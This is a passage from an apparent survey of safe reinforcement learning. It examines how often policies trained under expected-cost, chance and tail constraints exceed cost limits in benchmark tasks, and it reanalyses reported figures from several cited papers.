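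These two averages imply a minimum number of episodes that exceeded 25. For SAC-Lagrangian, a primal-dual method, the 100 episodes had a total cost of 4,800, of which the ten costliest accounted for 1,160. The other 90 therefore had a total cost of 3,640, but that total would have been at most 2,250 if none of them had exceeded 25. Each of the 90 cost at most 116, the average of the top ten, so at least 16 of them must have exceeded 25. The top ten did too, which makes at least 26 in all. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each algorithm, treating averages over the training runs as if they described a single run.

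| Algorithm | Training runs | Mean reward | Mean cost | Mean of ten costliest | Episodes over 25, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | at least 26 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | at least 26 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | at least 25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | at least 15 |
| CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | at most 30 |

Four of the five algorithms miss the expected-cost limit by a wide margin, so their exceedances don't show what a policy within that limit would do. They also don't contradict the regret and violation theorems, which cover different algorithms in environments with a finite number of states or a known linear structure. Only CPO meets the limit on average, but it earns very little reward, and its ten highest-cost episodes account for almost three quarters of its total cost.

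Some policies exceed the limit by far more. In the running task HalfCheetah, where each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the cost, one SAC-Lagrangian policy exceeded a cost of 250, ten times the limit, in 85 of 200 episodes. Its episodes fell into a low-cost group and a high-cost group, as Policy 2's did. But SAC-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit on expected cost in this task, with a mean cost of 308 over three runs.

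On Ant, a walking task, the same algorithm earned a high reward with a mean cost of 2.9 and a top-ten average of 6.1, so no more than about two episodes in 100 can have exceeded 25. Training on expected cost can therefore keep exceedances rare. Tetteh and Fleming saw low-cost tails together with high reward only on tasks where policies could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and well rewarded. All of those were locomotion tasks, so we can't tell from the experiments whether this or some other difference between walking and navigation explains the result.

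### Fewer exceedances, larger excesses

Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and counted the episodes that exceeded the cost limit of 25. They used OQ-SAC, a method that penalises the predicted average of the highest-cost outcomes. With one hazard, 10 of 100 episodes exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 40.9. With two hazards, only six did, but the ten highest-cost episodes averaged 116.2. Four of those ten were within the limit, so the other six must have averaged at least 177.

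The counts of 6 and 10 are too close to tell apart with 100 episodes each, but the difference in size is large. The two-hazard policy also earned a slightly negative reward, so it had not learned the task. The limit was exceeded in 38 episodes with four hazards, 66 with eight and 37 with sixteen. Each setting had only one training run, so the uneven pattern may be partly due to chance.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both the share of episodes over budget and the mean excess, $\max\{0, C - b\}$ averaged over all episodes. The paper compares methods that adapt to a new task over several episodes. On an Ant task, Safe AD exceeded its budget in 35.6 per cent of episodes and A-Lag in 18.4 per cent. Both had a mean excess of about 2.2 because A-Lag's overruns were larger, averaging about 12 compared with about 6 for Safe AD.

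A-Lag uses an adaptive multiplier on cost. Without the multiplier, A-Lag exceeded the budget slightly more often, in 21.0 per cent of episodes, but its mean excess was only 1.56.

### Counting wholly safe episodes

In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) measured how often a simulated ball or car stayed within a set of safe states for a whole episode. It had to move along an avenue (Run), drive in a circle (Circle) or reach goals among obstacles (Reach). Each episode had 200 steps, and at least 95 per cent of episodes were supposed to be safe at every step.

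The table compares three constraints by the percentage of episodes with at least one unsafe step at the end of training. The first constraint, the union-bound surrogate, limits the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.05 per episode. The second applies directly to the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. The third is a compromise that counts windows of six consecutive safe steps.

| Task | No constraint | Expected unsafe steps | Six-step windows | Whole trajectory |
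|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Run | 100 | 40 | 13 | 39 |
| Car, Run | 100 | 44 | 12 | 13 |
| Ball, Circle | 83 | 37 | 16 | 19 |
| Car, Circle | 45 | 25 | 18 | 4 |
| Ball, Reach | 68 | 34 | 20 | 24 |
| Car, Reach | 29 | 11 | 12 | 3 |

Any policy that meets this limit on expected cost has an unsafe step in at most 5 per cent of its episodes. The car policy with 44 per cent in the second column must therefore have averaged at least 0.44 unsafe steps per episode, nearly nine times the limit. The limit would have been strict enough if training had enforced it.

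Only two of the 18 constrained results reach the 95 per cent target, both for the car under the whole-trajectory constraint. This constraint also severely reduced reward. In Run, the ball's reward was about 3, compared with 374 under the limit on expected unsafe steps and 380 with the six-step windows. Chen and Paternain attribute this to noisy gradient estimates, since the signal depends on all 200 steps. The reported spreads describe the last 100 running averages within training, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

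A fairer comparison matches policies by the safety they achieve rather than by their safety targets. Chen and colleagues did this for a robot crossing a map with five obstacles. They trained policies with many different fixed penalties, some on the number of unsafe steps and some on the probability of an unsafe trajectory. They then ran each policy for 500 episodes from random starting points.

Among policies with the same share of wholly safe episodes, those trained on trajectory probability generally earned more reward. The same was true in a longer task with one obstacle and a simpler type of policy. This agrees with the theoretical result that the surrogate loses reward by counting every unsafe step. A scatter plot shows the difference, but the paper doesn't state its size.

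In a simulated moon landing, the same researchers required the lander's speed to stay below 0.9 at every step in at least 95 per cent of episodes. They trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy 200 times. The lander broke the speed limit in 15.7 per cent of episodes when trained without a constraint and in 11.0 per cent with a cumulative constraint. With the probability constraint, it broke the limit in 6.7 per cent of episodes using the basic gradient estimate and in 4.7 per cent using the less noisy one, which was the only method to meet the target.

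The mean and standard deviation of safety results don't show whether the bad results come from one training run or are scattered across runs. On a car navigation task, Chen and colleagues report a safety of 89.4 per cent for the cumulative constraint, with a standard deviation of 29.8 percentage points, close to the maximum of 30.8 for that mean. Numbers like these arise when about nine results in ten are close to 100 per cent and the tenth is close to zero. If the bad results all come from one training run, a designer could discard that policy after testing it, but if they are scattered across runs, every policy has a problem.

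### When the expected-cost limit is too strict

The opposite fault appears in a power-grid simulation by Lu and Yi. A battery at one node of a 14-node network charges, discharges or stays idle, and the cost measures how badly transmission lines are overloaded. The constraint allows the discounted total cost to exceed 0.30 with probability at most 0.15. Markov's inequality guarantees this only if the expected cost is limited to $0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.045$.

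The tighter limit is safe, but it excludes the best policy. Among the 145 battery policies considered, the best one under the chance constraint earns 4.46376. Under the expected-cost limit, the best single policy earns 4.45213 and the best random mixture of policies earns 4.45525. The mixture earns only about 0.2 per cent less than the best policy under the chance constraint, but this percentage means little because the rewards come from rescaling operating costs to a range of 0 to 1.

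The expected-cost learner also needed more data than the chance-constrained learner. Lu and Yi gave both learners a simulator and the same kind of confidence sets, and ran the experiment 60 times at each sample size. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the chance-constrained learner returned a policy in 59 trials, though not yet the best one. With 5,000 samples per state and action, or 4.4 million in total, it found the best policy every time.

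The expected-cost learner returned no policy at any tested size up to 10,000 samples per state and action. At 20,000 it returned a policy in every trial, with an average reward of 4.45271, which rose only to 4.45489 with a million samples. One likely reason is that its pessimistic estimate of expected cost had to fall below 0.045 before it could accept a policy. More data would bring it closer to the best mixture, but not to the chance-constrained optimum.

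The loss can be much larger. In a smaller test problem with one bad state, a trajectory's discounted cost should exceed 0.50 with probability at most 0.13, which corresponds to an expected-cost limit of 0.065. With eight million samples for each uncertain state and action, the chance-constrained learner earned 4.40 and the expected-cost learner 3.91, about 11 per cent less. An early visit to the bad state has a discounted cost of almost 1, so it uses up about twice as much of the expected-cost limit as a visit that only just exceeded 0.50.

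Lu and Yi also trained a randomised policy on this problem with their policy-gradient method, using 168 million trajectories, and then tested it on 602,267 fresh ones. About 12.6 per cent exceeded the threshold, close to the allowed 13 per cent, and the policy passed. This is one of the few experiments that report an exceedance probability with a statistical guarantee for it, but the problem has only ten states and the result comes from one training run.

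### Tighter limits and tail-aware training

Training with a lower expected-cost limit can also help neural-network policies stay within the original limit. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah once with a limit of 10 instead of 25. The ten test episodes with the highest cost had an average cost of 0. The policy still earned a reward of 1,693, compared with an average of 3,255 for the unsafe policies trained with the original limit.

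They did not have the same success on PointGoal1, where they tried stronger penalties, a budget included in the state, multipliers driven by the costliest episodes, and predictions of the cost distribution. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the costliest tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. Including the budget in the state makes the right policy representable, but a neural network may still fail to learn it.

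Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, introduced by Yang and colleagues in 2021, limits the predicted average cost in the tail of the distribution instead of the mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming tested their own version of it on four locomotion tasks, with three runs each. It kept the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes below 25 in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its reward on Ant was large and negative. The same average was 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper.

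The algorithm can miss its target because it predicts discounted future cost and assumes a normal distribution, while the test uses the undiscounted costs of complete episodes. This version also kept the penalty weight fixed, so it is a weak test of the original algorithm. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah, but its probability of exceeding the limit could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

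### Papers that report only averages

Some methods track every exceedance in training, but their evaluations don't include a count. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), Jiang, Mai and colleagues add the accumulated cost to the state and reduce the reward only in trajectories that exceed the limit. Their theory covers chance constraints, but for their experiments they report mean reward and mean cost over five runs. They leave out chance-constraint results because they know of no earlier method to compare with.

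They do compare their method with Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic under a tail constraint. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, runs that algorithm in Safety Gym with an almost risk-neutral setting that averages over the costliest 90 per cent of outcomes. For Policy 2, this average is 1.11, hardly more than the mean of 1, although a tenth of its trajectories cost 10.

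Papers closer to the regret theorems usually measure the quantity their theorems bound. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its guarantee concerns expected cost and does not cover every realised trajectory, so its experiments average costs over separate test trajectories. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) runs 48 episodes in each round, averages their costs and reports the signed violation over all rounds. Its eight-step experiment had 324 rounds, or 15,552 episodes, and counting the episodes that exceeded the limit would have required no further runs.
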